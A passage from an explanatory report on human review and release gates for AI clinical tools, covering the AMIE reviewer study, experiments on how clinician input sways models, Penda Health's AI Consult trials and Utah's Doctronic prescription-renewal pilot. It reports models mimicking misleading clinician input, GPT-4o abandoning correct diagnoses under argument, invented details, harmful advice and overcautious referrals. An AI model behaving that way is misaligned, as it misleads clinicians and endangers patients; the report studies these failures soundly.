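| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

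AMIE followed the rules about as well as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants did, and gave the reviewers better work. The last row matters more for judging the gate. The reviewers' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. The raters judged the reviewer's decision about AMIE's message to be right in only half the cases. In most of the others, they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately.

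Vedadi and colleagues suggest that this could partly be regression towards the mean, because a diagnosis that is already good has more room to get worse than to improve. The reviewers may also have been writing for a purpose, such as billing, that the raters did not have in mind. Although the review did not reliably improve the diagnoses, the reviewers consistently corrected details that AMIE had invented, and their edits tended to improve its plans for follow-up.

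Reviewing AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' cases, probably because AMIE's notes were longer. Reviewing an AMIE case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full consultation by text, but the consultation time comes from an earlier study with different doctors, so this comparison is weaker than one between groups in the same trial.

The simulation also left out much of what makes a hold difficult. The actors had scripts with known answers, and nobody's condition worsened while a message waited for approval. The reviewers could not contact the patient directly, and some said in interviews that they wanted to. The clinicians had no training in this way of working, which goes against the habits of doctors in particular, so their scores probably underestimate what they can do. A single rater judged whether each interview contained individual advice. This is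 often unclear, and in earlier AMIE conversations three raters agreed on only 80% of replies. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

### Are the doctor and the model independent checks?

A review works best when the doctor and the model make different mistakes. Suppose a doctor misses the right diagnosis in 30% of cases and a model misses it in 20%. If their errors are independent, both miss it in only 6% of cases. But if the doctor tells the model what she thinks before asking for a diagnosis, the model can repeat her mistakes.

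Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this effect in eight models with different amounts of reasoning, 21 configurations in all. They used 61 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and asked each model for possible diagnoses and next steps under three conditions:

- The model saw only the case.
- The model also saw an expert's list of diagnoses, which included the right one, and the expert's next steps.
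- The model saw a misleading list without the right diagnosis, along with next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest and that could delay care or harm the patient.

The lists influenced the models, even though the models had been instructed to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician. The expert's list raised the share of answers that included the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, although some of that gain must be copying, since the list contained the answer. The misleading list lowered the share by 5.4 points on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, while Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning was unaffected.

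In the example above, a drop of 5.4 points would make the model miss 25.4% of the diagnoses the doctor has missed, so the doctor and model would both fail in 7.6% of all cases. With GPT-4o's drop, they would both fail in 14.9%, more than twice the rate for independent checks. The real figures could be higher, because the cases that mislead a doctor may also be harder for the model.

Clinicians rated how much harm each misleading next step could do. On average, the models repeated 32% of the steps rated potentially fatal at least once in 20 attempts, and GPT-4o repeated 78%.

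In another experiment, the researchers argued with a model after it had chosen a diagnosis. They argued for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong and for a plausible incorrect one if it was right. GPT-4o changed its diagnosis 100% of the time when the researchers were right and 97% of the time when they were wrong. The ratio of these percentages is 1.03, so by Bayes' rule, a change in GPT-4o's diagnosis is almost no evidence of who is right.

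GPT-5 without reasoning accepted 86% of the correct arguments and 46% of the wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.9. With more reasoning, it accepted about 26% and 6%, a ratio of about 4. Its acceptance was then stronger evidence that an argument was correct, but it also rejected roughly three-quarters of the correct arguments. That would be a serious drawback in the apixaban case, where the doctor needs to correct the agent's mistake.

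These experiments do not show how many patients would receive worse care, because no doctors read the models' answers. The researchers wrote the misleading lists themselves, and both the lists and the arguments were tidier than what a busy clinician would type. The published cases may also have been in some models' training data, which would make those models harder to mislead on these cases than on a new patient. A supplementary test using notes that 28 clinicians had written on other cases gave similar results, but it included only GPT-4o.

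One simple measure was to add a sentence to the clinician's input saying that she was not confident in her reasoning. In the three models tested, this recovered the right diagnoses lost to misleading input without reducing the benefit of expert input, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps. Another was to run the model 20 times and keep only the steps that appeared in more than half of the answers. This cut the share of potentially fatal steps repeated from 32% to 5% and kept 73% of the helpful ones. GPT-4o still repeated 30% of the potentially fatal steps because it made the same mistakes consistently.

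### Why more trust does not mean deserved trust

If doctors miss errors in finished text, showing them how the AI reached its answer might help. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o3 model without tools to an agentic version that could search guidelines, analyse images and use clinical calculators. Three doctors judged both versions' reasoning and answers on 315 exam and textbook cases with medical images.

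In one case, a young woman with poorly controlled asthma had a very fast heartbeat. The model without tools recommended adenosine, the standard treatment. The agentic version also considered adenosine, but it searched for the drug's safety in asthma, found a guideline that advised against it, and switched to verapamil, the correct answer. The doctors could follow every step, which would give them reason to trust this reasoning more.

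The doctors preferred the agentic version's reasoning in 265 of the 315 cases. But only 110 of its answers were correct, even though each could list up to five options. So the doctors preferred its reasoning in at least 155 cases where its answer was wrong.

Trust is deserved when people trust correct answers more than wrong ones. Suppose a new display makes doctors accept 95% of correct answers instead of 80%, and 60% of wrong answers instead of 30%. The doctors now trust the answers more, but they also accept twice as many wrong ones. Researchers can't distinguish this change from an improvement using an average trust score.

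Yan and colleagues' data allow a better test, because the doctors also ranked the agentic model's final answers against those of two models without tools. They put the agentic answer first in 105 of the 110 cases where it was correct (95%) and in 49 of the 205 where it was wrong (24%), so their rankings did contain useful information. Still, nearly one in three of the agentic answers they ranked first were wrong (49 of 154).

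The study can't show how many of those 49 answers the doctors would have acted on, because they had to rank one of the three answers first even if all three were bad. Another language model graded the answers for correctness and may have graded some incorrectly. Three doctors are too few to represent the profession. The study ran in June 2025 and used a model that newer ones now outperform.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cautions more generally that the reasoning a language model displays is further output, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer and so needs checking too. By contrast, a doctor can check a simple scoring rule by reading it, because the rule produces the result. A link to a guideline is more useful than displayed reasoning, because the doctor can open it and see whether it applies to her patient.

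### What clinicians report about their own checking

Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a large teaching hospital in Timișoara, Romania. Of the 126 people whose answers they analysed, 56 used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week. These 56 mostly used ChatGPT, and mostly for referral letters and discharge summaries.

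These regular users said they checked 70% of the AI's outputs line by line before adding them to the record. Thirty-six of the 56 had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care. They reported checking 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for the others. Users who trusted the AI more reported checking less.

All of these figures are self-reported, and people may overestimate how carefully they check. Finding errors may make people check more, but people who check more will also find more errors, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the two. Skipping a check may also be reasonable, for example on a short translation. The survey does not show how many errors reached patients' records. Nor does checking a document guarantee finding its errors, since the doctors in the portal study read the drafts and still missed most of them.

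### Which ways of reviewing help?

People often suggest putting the source next to each claim. AMIE's reviewers had the interview transcript beside the note and consistently corrected invented details. But the study had no version without the transcript, so it can't show how much the transcript helped. Sources may also increase trust more than accuracy. In Yan and colleagues' study, a cited guideline or paper was the most common reason for preferring the agentic reasoning, but misapplied evidence was the second most common reason for rejecting it.

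Showing only the cardiologist's letter would make an unsafe apixaban restart look well supported, so the display also needs to include evidence against the proposal and show what is missing. Stoiacovici and colleagues recommend checking a draft against the patient's record instead of reading it for plausibility, because fluent text gives no sign that something has been left out. They cite a blinded comparison of 100 discharge summaries in which the AI summaries were as good overall as the doctors' but contained more errors, mostly omissions.

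Another suggestion is that reviewers form their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's answer first when a model is easily swayed, so that the clinician's view cannot influence it. A hospital can do both by recording the two judgements before sharing either. For the restart, the doctor would read the chart and record "restart", "wait" or "need a blood count" without seeing the agent's proposal. The system would then show her both, and any disagreement would be a reason to look again.

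Lopez and colleagues' results support the half of this design that protects the model, because the models included the right diagnosis more often when they weren't given misleading input. None of the experiments described here tested the half that protects the doctor. Protecting the doctor this way also takes more time, since she has to work through the case herself, so it makes most sense for actions that could do serious or irreversible harm. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* proposes, as a hypothesis for future studies, that doctors who rely on AI too often may lose the skills they need to review it, which would be another reason for them to keep reasoning for themselves.

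Hospitals could also give reviewers fewer and harder cases. AMIE's reviewers saw no clinically significant reason to edit 55% of its messages, so much of their effort went into messages that were already good enough. The selective gate in the decision-theory section held 300 of 1,000 recommendations, which contained 86 of the 100 errors. If reviewers catch a third of the errors they see, they would stop about 33 by checking all 1,000 recommendations, and about 29 by checking only the 300 held, with 70% fewer recommendations to review.

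Reviewers might also pay more attention when errors are common. If their catch rate rose from 33% to 39%, checking the 300 would stop as many errors as checking everything. The portal study gives some reason to doubt this, because its doctors missed most of the errors even though 22% of the drafts contained them, not far below the 29% among the held cases here. A test would need to give similar reviewers batches with different error rates.

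The published summaries of the portal study also do not report how often doctors made a good draft worse, the human equivalent of a false hold. A hospital can measure both kinds of mistake by mixing test drafts that contain known errors with sound ones, as long as no test draft can reach a patient. Twenty planted errors are enough to tell a weak reviewer from a fairly good one. A reviewer who catches 7 of the 20 has a true catch rate of roughly 18% to 57%, while one who catches 16 has a rate of roughly 58% to 92%.

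## Studies in live care: what stops, holds and review cost

In 2006, two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia tested what happens when software blocks prescriptions that combine the blood thinner warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a sulfa antibiotic. The antibiotic makes serious bleeding more likely in people who take warfarin. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, who published the trial in 2010, randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to standard practice or to a "nearly hard stop". A doctor in the hard-stop group who tried to combine the drugs had to phone the pharmacy before continuing, as International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* explained.

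According to Penn Medicine, the clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for the two drugs, and 342 of them triggered the rule. The researchers counted a case as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened in 111 of 194 cases with the stop (57%) and in 20 of 148 without it (14%).

The university's review board, which protects people in research, ended the trial after six months. In the hard-stop group, four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately had received it late, two of them waiting for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. Penn Medicine reported that the delays harmed nobody, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quoted Strom as saying that the stop "actually hurt people". The People's Pharmacy, a consumer site, put the delays at up to three days and blamed distracted prescribers.

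Clinicians dropped 111 of the 194 blocked orders, but at the control group's rate they would have dropped about 26 anyway, so the stop prevented about 85. It also caused four dangerous delays, or one for every 21 orders prevented. The stop did more good than harm only if the average dangerous delay did less than 21 times the harm that the average prevented order would have done. That is uncertain, because many patients who take both drugs never bleed and the main result counted reorders instead of bleeds. Four delays are also too few to estimate their rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 5% of blocked orders.

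The trial tested a fixed rule that blocked clinicians' own orders, not a gate on AI proposals. A doctor had already decided that each patient needed the drug. An AI agent's proposal may have no such decision behind it, as in the apixaban case, so a gate on agents could well stop a larger share of wrong actions. The doctor could also still write the prescription herself. But a gate could still cause delays, because any hold depends on someone following it up. In Philadelphia, that meant a busy prescriber phoning the pharmacy. For the woman with the ulcer, someone has to phone her family doctor on day 9.

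### Hard stops and warnings that doctors can dismiss

Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, define a hard stop as an alert that either prevents an action or requires a third party to override the alert. TechTarget quotes their review as finding that clinicians accepted hard stops well in two studies, and the researchers in one study attributed this to how rarely the stops appeared. The reviewers also warn that stops are more likely to have unintended consequences when designers have not tested them with users.

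*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviews 69 studies of prescribing alerts, most of which interrupted the clinician. Almost all the studies reported better prescribing, and most of those that reported patient outcomes found a benefit. In one heart-surgery study, however, surgical wound infections rose after the hospital introduced an alert to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics. This does not prove that the alert caused the infections, but it is a good reason to measure patient outcomes as well as prescribing.

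Most alerts let the clinician proceed. The unreviewed preprint *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimates that clinicians override 80% of drug interaction warnings (95% confidence interval 73% to 87%). Individual studies reported rates from 55% to 96%.

A high override rate does not by itself show that clinicians are careless. If 20 of 100 warnings matter, a doctor who overrides only the 80 irrelevant ones makes no mistakes, while a doctor who overrides 80 at random dismisses about 16 of the 20 that matter. Both have an override rate of 80%. In the studies, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3% to over 90%. Only five of the 44 studies in the review assessed clinical outcomes.

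Researchers often attribute overrides to alert fatigue, in which too many irrelevant warnings lead people to ignore the important ones. But Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews included a way to measure it, which was to count alerts. They recommend looking for a significant, lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

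The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If doctors are tired of warnings in general, their override rates should be similar for every type, and showing fewer irrelevant warnings should help. In one study that Ray and colleagues discuss, the rates varied by type. Drug-interaction warnings had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate, which may mean that clinicians underestimated these warnings. If so, explaining the danger more clearly might work better than showing fewer of them. A hospital could apply the same test to a gate by tracking how reviewers respond to correct holds of each type.

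### AI feedback in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Its AI Consult software uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a patient's notes while the clinician is still working. A green mark means the software found no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge, but she can then continue without changing anything.

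In AI Consult, the AI checks a person's decisions, which reverses the usual arrangement. A red alert is weaker than a hold because it doesn't require anyone to supply more evidence. The software is still useful evidence about gates because it interrupts people only when it rates a problem as serious.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied it in 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly given half the clinicians access. The comparison covered 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without it. Physicians who did not know which group a visit belonged to rated the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits. These are the results after a one-month introductory period:

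| Type of error | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 14 |

The last two columns together imply that the raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. UCSF CODEX's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* argues that the unusually high error rate without the tool and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the benefit. Pairs of raters also agreed only modestly on which visits contained errors, scoring between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

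The raters saw only the written records, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit, and fewer than four in ten answered. Of those who did, 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

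The study also shows how well the colours would work as a gate's score. The raters found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the last alert about treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. A gate that released only green treatments would still have let many errors through. For the choice of tests, the error rates were 29% for red, 33% for yellow and 31% for green, so the colours did not help identify errors. A hospital would need to validate such a score separately for each type of action.

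### What Penda changed during the rollout

Penda first planned to run the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. So Penda moved the check to when the clinician finishes a field in the record, such as the diagnosis. The same problem could arise in the discharge case if a doctor tells the patient to restart apixaban before the gate has checked the prescription.

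Penda also had to adjust the threshold for a red alert. The early version interrupted clinicians too often about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda made that rule more lenient, but missing vital signs still triggered a red alert. In testing, acknowledging one alert could start another check on unfinished notes and produce a series of inappropriate alerts, until engineers changed the trigger. Penda added the green mark later because, without it, clinicians had waited in case a warning was still coming.

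Responses became slow only in live use, when many clinicians were using the system at once. Penda rewrote the software so that the average response took less than three seconds. It had already chosen a faster model over more capable reasoning models, because feedback that arrived late was less likely to change anything.

Even then, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. In the first weeks, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert, counting alerts hidden from clinicians in the group without access. After Penda started coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with colleagues, the rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% during the introductory month, which could be due to chance, and 13% afterwards. Other things changed over the same period, so the coaching may not fully explain the larger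 reduction.

Clinicians also learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check of any category was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and hardly changed in the other group. But the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suggest that they may have disengaged. A clinic-wide average can hide such clinicians, so a hospital should track how each reviewer responds to holds.

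### A later randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested AI Consult in 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

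Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were instead 23% lower with AI Consult (confidence interval 45% lower to 8% higher). The groups were spread unevenly across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. Because the confidence interval includes no effect, the trial shows no clear benefit to patients, but a modest benefit remains possible.

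The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which few interventions in primary care could achieve. Clinicians also received no extra incentives to use the tool, unlike those in the later part of the first study. An expert panel did judge the AI group's recorded diagnoses and treatment plans to be more appropriate.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 72% of cases.

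### When the AI's advice was wrong

An earlier version of the software had the reverse problem. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 cases (7.8%), and 67 of these (58%) ended up in the final notes. That share is close to the two-thirds of planted errors that doctors missed in the patient-message experiment.

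In 118 cases, the advice led the clinician to remove a risk in the original notes. The tool corrected more cases than it visibly made worse, but the counts do not show which harms were more serious. A gate that stopped only the harmful recommendations would clearly have improved the tool.

Penda's own staff had previously audited 100 cases from this generation of the software and found no harmful advice. If the true rate was 7.8%, fewer than one in 1,000 such audits would find none. The staff probably applied a more lenient standard, or the software or cases had since changed. Either explanation is a reason to have outsiders check a gate before a hospital relaxes it.

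### The costs of withholding

A hold can cost a hospital and its patients in five ways, and researchers have measured some of them much better than others.

| Cost | Evidence from live care | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Four urgent treatments came late among 194 blocked orders | How much harm the delays did |
| Reviewer time | Visits took 3.4 minutes longer in the first Penda study, but about the same time in the trial | Why the results differ |
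| Workarounds | Penda found clinicians writing up visits after patients had collected their medicines | How often people bypass a gate |
| Habituation | Clinicians override about 80% of drug-interaction warnings | How many overrides are wrong, and whether responses worsen over time |
| Benefit forgone | Hidden alerts might have prevented three safety incidents | Whether clinicians would have acted on them |

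**Delay** is most dangerous when a patient's condition can worsen within hours, as with sepsis (an infection that has begun to damage the organs) or an infant with low oxygen. In these cases, a gate should alert a clinician immediately even if it holds the treatment order. An agent that suspects sepsis could page the doctor at once while the antibiotic order awaits her approval. If she doesn't answer within a few minutes, the gate should page someone else, because leaving the order in a queue could be worse than a mistaken prescription.

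**Reviewer time** was substantial in the first Penda study, where the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. At one treatment error avoided per 14 visits, the extra time comes to about 48 minutes per error, although clinicians also avoided other errors in that time. If nothing else limited their work, clinicians would see about a fifth fewer patients an hour, and the waiting times described in the decision-theory section would grow quickly. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, perhaps because clinicians without coaching spent less time on the alerts.

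AI drafts of messages to patients pose a similar problem. The doctor has to read every draft, but a draft saves her time only when she uses it. If reading takes 20 seconds and a usable draft saves 60 seconds of writing, after allowing for edits, she has to use more than a third of the drafts to save time overall. If a careful check takes 40 seconds, she has to use more than two-thirds. A hospital therefore needs to measure reading time and reply time along with the share of drafts used, because a high share alone could mean that doctors are skipping the check.

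Workarounds can be hard to see. When a Penda clinician wrote up a visit after the patient had left with the medicine, the record showed that the software had checked the case, but the alert had come too late to matter. Penda coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit. It also used unresolved alerts as a performance measure, which could create another workaround, because a clinician can sometimes clear a red alert by rewording the notes without changing the treatment.

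**Habituation** takes time, so a short pilot may miss it. A single override rate cannot reveal it either, because it does not show whether people responded better when the warnings were new.

**Benefit forgone** is the good that a correct recommendation would have done if someone had received it and acted on it. Penda's first study provides rare evidence of this loss because the software also ran in shadow mode, with its alerts hidden, for clinicians without access. Five safety reports came from that group, and in three of them a red alert might have prevented the lapse if the clinician had seen it. One concerned a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, who died. The hidden alerts had recommended closer examination of the heart and lungs.

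The reviewers knew how these cases had ended, which makes a warning look more decisive than it might have seemed at the time. Showing an alert also does not always prevent harm. In the AI group, an infant with low oxygen died after the software repeatedly recommended giving oxygen. This happened early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear properly, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

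### Comparing strict and lenient gates

No published trial appears to have randomised how strict a gate on generative AI is. The Penda trial compared having the tool with not having it, so it cannot show whether more or fewer red alerts would have been better. The Philadelphia trial varied how firmly software blocked an order, but only for one fixed rule about two drugs.

A hospital network could run such a trial by assigning some clinicians to a gate that holds only the most doubtful proposals and others to one that holds more. With the Penda trial's allowance for similarities among each clinician's patients, the trial would need roughly 220,000 patients to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.8%. A smaller trial could first measure unsafe releases, false holds and delays, which are more common than treatment failures in some settings. Independent clinicians would have to judge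 a random sample of released proposals as well as held ones.

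## Deployed systems and incidents: where release rules worked and failed

Utah is testing a release rule that will loosen in stages if the trial goes well. Since December 2025, people there have been able to ask an AI system made by Doctronic to renew prescriptions for long-term conditions. They pay $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. For now, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Later, doctors would review renewals only after the software has sent them, and eventually only a sample.

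State and federal laws do not technically allow an AI program to handle prescriptions (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026). Utah waived those requirements for the pilot, and the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

### How Doctronic decides on a renewal

*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) describes the procedure. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software matches the name, then looks up her prescriptions in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. It asks her what the drug is for and whether it is working, and also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It sends the request to a doctor if it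 finds a newer prescription with a different dose, or if the case is complex or falls outside clinical guidelines.

Doctronic's software cannot start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it covers only about 190 common drugs. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%, so in at least 18% of cases the plans matched although the diagnoses did not. A matching plan is therefore weak evidence that the software assessed the case correctly, though the different diagnoses may be harmless, since different minor infections often need the same advice. The company's two founders co-wrote the study, and urgent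 care is a different task from deciding whether a long-term drug is still suitable.

Apixaban is on Doctronic's list. Suppose the woman with the ulcer goes home on day 6 and requests a renewal that evening with a photograph of her old bottle. Her name, the drug and the dose all match the dispensing record, which lists what pharmacies handed out and would not show that a hospital doctor had stopped the drug. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that a prescription may still look active in dispensing data when a discharge summary shows that a doctor stopped the drug.

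After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the Office proposed extra conditions for apixaban and two similar drugs. The software would ask about signs of bleeding, use of aspirin and similar painkillers, and recent or planned procedures, and any "yes" would send the request to a doctor. The woman had an endoscopy four days earlier, so her renewal would go to a doctor if she answered truthfully. The Office also wanted current laboratory results on file before release and a doctor's visit at around day 90. Like the invented hospital's table, these conditions match the evidence required to the consequence of a mistake. The Office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, records that one drug was removed but gives no details about the apixaban conditions.

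The Office decided not to require the patient's full medical record or a free video appointment before a renewal. Many people have no regular doctor (22% of Utah adults, by one estimate), and pharmacists and telehealth companies already renew prescriptions with little information. The Office recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or see a doctor, and note the reason if they decline.

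The Office argues, in part, that Doctronic's list already excludes the drugs for which a full record matters most. But in the same memo, the Office asks for laboratory results for apixaban and for chlorthalidone, a diuretic, so at least some listed drugs do need that kind of evidence. The Office also concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine her, while Doctronic's software can do neither. Comparing the software with pharmacists and telehealth could at best show that it is no worse than some existing services, not that the software or those services are safe.

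### Two readings of the number 250

The agreement requires a doctor to review renewals in advance for the first 250 patients, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the same rule. Becker's Hospital Review and *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, report a much stricter rule, with doctors reviewing the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.

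If doctors find no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. If those renewals are spread evenly over 20 drug classes, each class has only 12 or 13, and a dozen renewals without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to about 22%. The rule in the agreement could therefore let the software act alone on drugs for which doctors had reviewed only a few of its renewals. Under the stricter rule, doctors would review 5,000 renewals, or 250 per class, and could apply the 1.2% limit to each class separately.

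The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that phase two can begin only after the software has shown consistent safety in phase one, so a count alone will not be enough. In phase two, a clinician would review prescriptions soon after the software issues them, and in phase three doctors would check random samples. Healthesystems reads the contract as requiring phase-two review of every renewal decision among the next 1,000 patients. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of phase-two cases, which would leave about nine in ten errors unseen.

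Review after the fact works well for drugs that do harm slowly, such as a cholesterol drug, but it can come too late for apixaban, which can do harm quickly. A state could therefore keep advance review for a few drugs long after dropping it for the rest.

A random sample is better for estimating the error rate than for protecting individual patients. Suppose the software renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and gets 1% of them wrong. Doctors who review a random 100 would see no errors in more than a third of months, even though about ten wrong renewals had gone out each month.

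In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment, because patients can otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every decision. That will no longer be true once phase two begins. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one seven months into the partnership.

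### What doctors thought of the software's decisions

Doctronic's doctors compared their own judgement with the software's during the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. The first or second doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. When the software referred a case to a doctor, the doctor thought the referral was right 69% of the time and overcautious 31%.

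If the last two percentages apply to every case the software did not renew, 1,000 requests would break down like this:

| Software's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agrees | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wants more information, second approves | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor approves | 22 |
| Refer to a doctor | Doctor agrees | 193 |
| Refer to a doctor | Doctor finds it overcautious | 87 |

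The software made 87 false holds and 22 potentially unsafe recommendations. Doctors had to review about 33 recommended renewals for each one that neither doctor would approve.

Whether that review is worthwhile depends on the drug. At a 3% error rate, under the decision-theory rule for a perfect check, the review is worthwhile if it costs no more than 0.15 units per renewal when the harm from an error is 5, 1.2 when it is 40, and 12 when it is 400. These values are invented, and the real error rate probably also varies by drug.

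The 97% approval rate is less reassuring because second doctors saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so they could raise the rate but not lower it. If they had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first doctor approved, and had questioned 9% of those, another 59 would have been in doubt.

The doctors also judged each renewal from the information the software had collected. If the woman with the ulcer had not mentioned her hospital stay, the doctor and the software could both have approved apixaban, and the case would have counted as agreement. The State of Utah reports that doctors agree with the software as often as with each other, which is a sensible comparison, but two doctors with the same incomplete information can make the same mistake. The American College of Physicians likewise argues that agreement rates alone do not show that the software is safe to use independently.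 The state has begun an independent evaluation, which would be most useful if the evaluators could see hospital and laboratory records that the software did not.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the software to approve more renewals where it has been overcautious. Unless the software can distinguish the 87 overcautious referrals from the 193 justified ones, a looser setting would approve some renewals from both groups. The agreement rates from phase one would then come from a more cautious version than the one the state was about to let act alone, so doctors should measure agreement again after any such change.

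After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its disagreements with the doctors as posing no, minor or minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, but the Office considers them unlikely to harm typical users.

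A patient who bleeds three weeks after a renewal may go to a hospital that doesn't know Doctronic was involved, and any connection may go unreported. A doctor approved every renewal, so even a complete count of incidents would reflect the software and the doctor working together. It could not show how many patients would have come to harm if the software had acted alone, which Utah needs to know before it drops advance review.

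The pilot also does not yet show how much good the renewals do, because the Office planned to measure most benefits only in later phases. Its policy memo cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. But some of Doctronic's users would have got their renewal elsewhere, so the benefit depends on how many would otherwise have gone without. The state could measure this by comparing people who get immediate access to the service with similar people who have to wait.

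### A reviewer who found the error and saved it anyway

Utah's phase one relies on a person to stop bad recommendations. At a family doctors' practice in London, a person spotted an AI system's mistake, but it still got into the patient's record. The patient, a healthy man in his mid-twenties, had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, according to *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025). The practice used Annie, an Anima Health tool that suggests summaries and medical codes for incoming documents.

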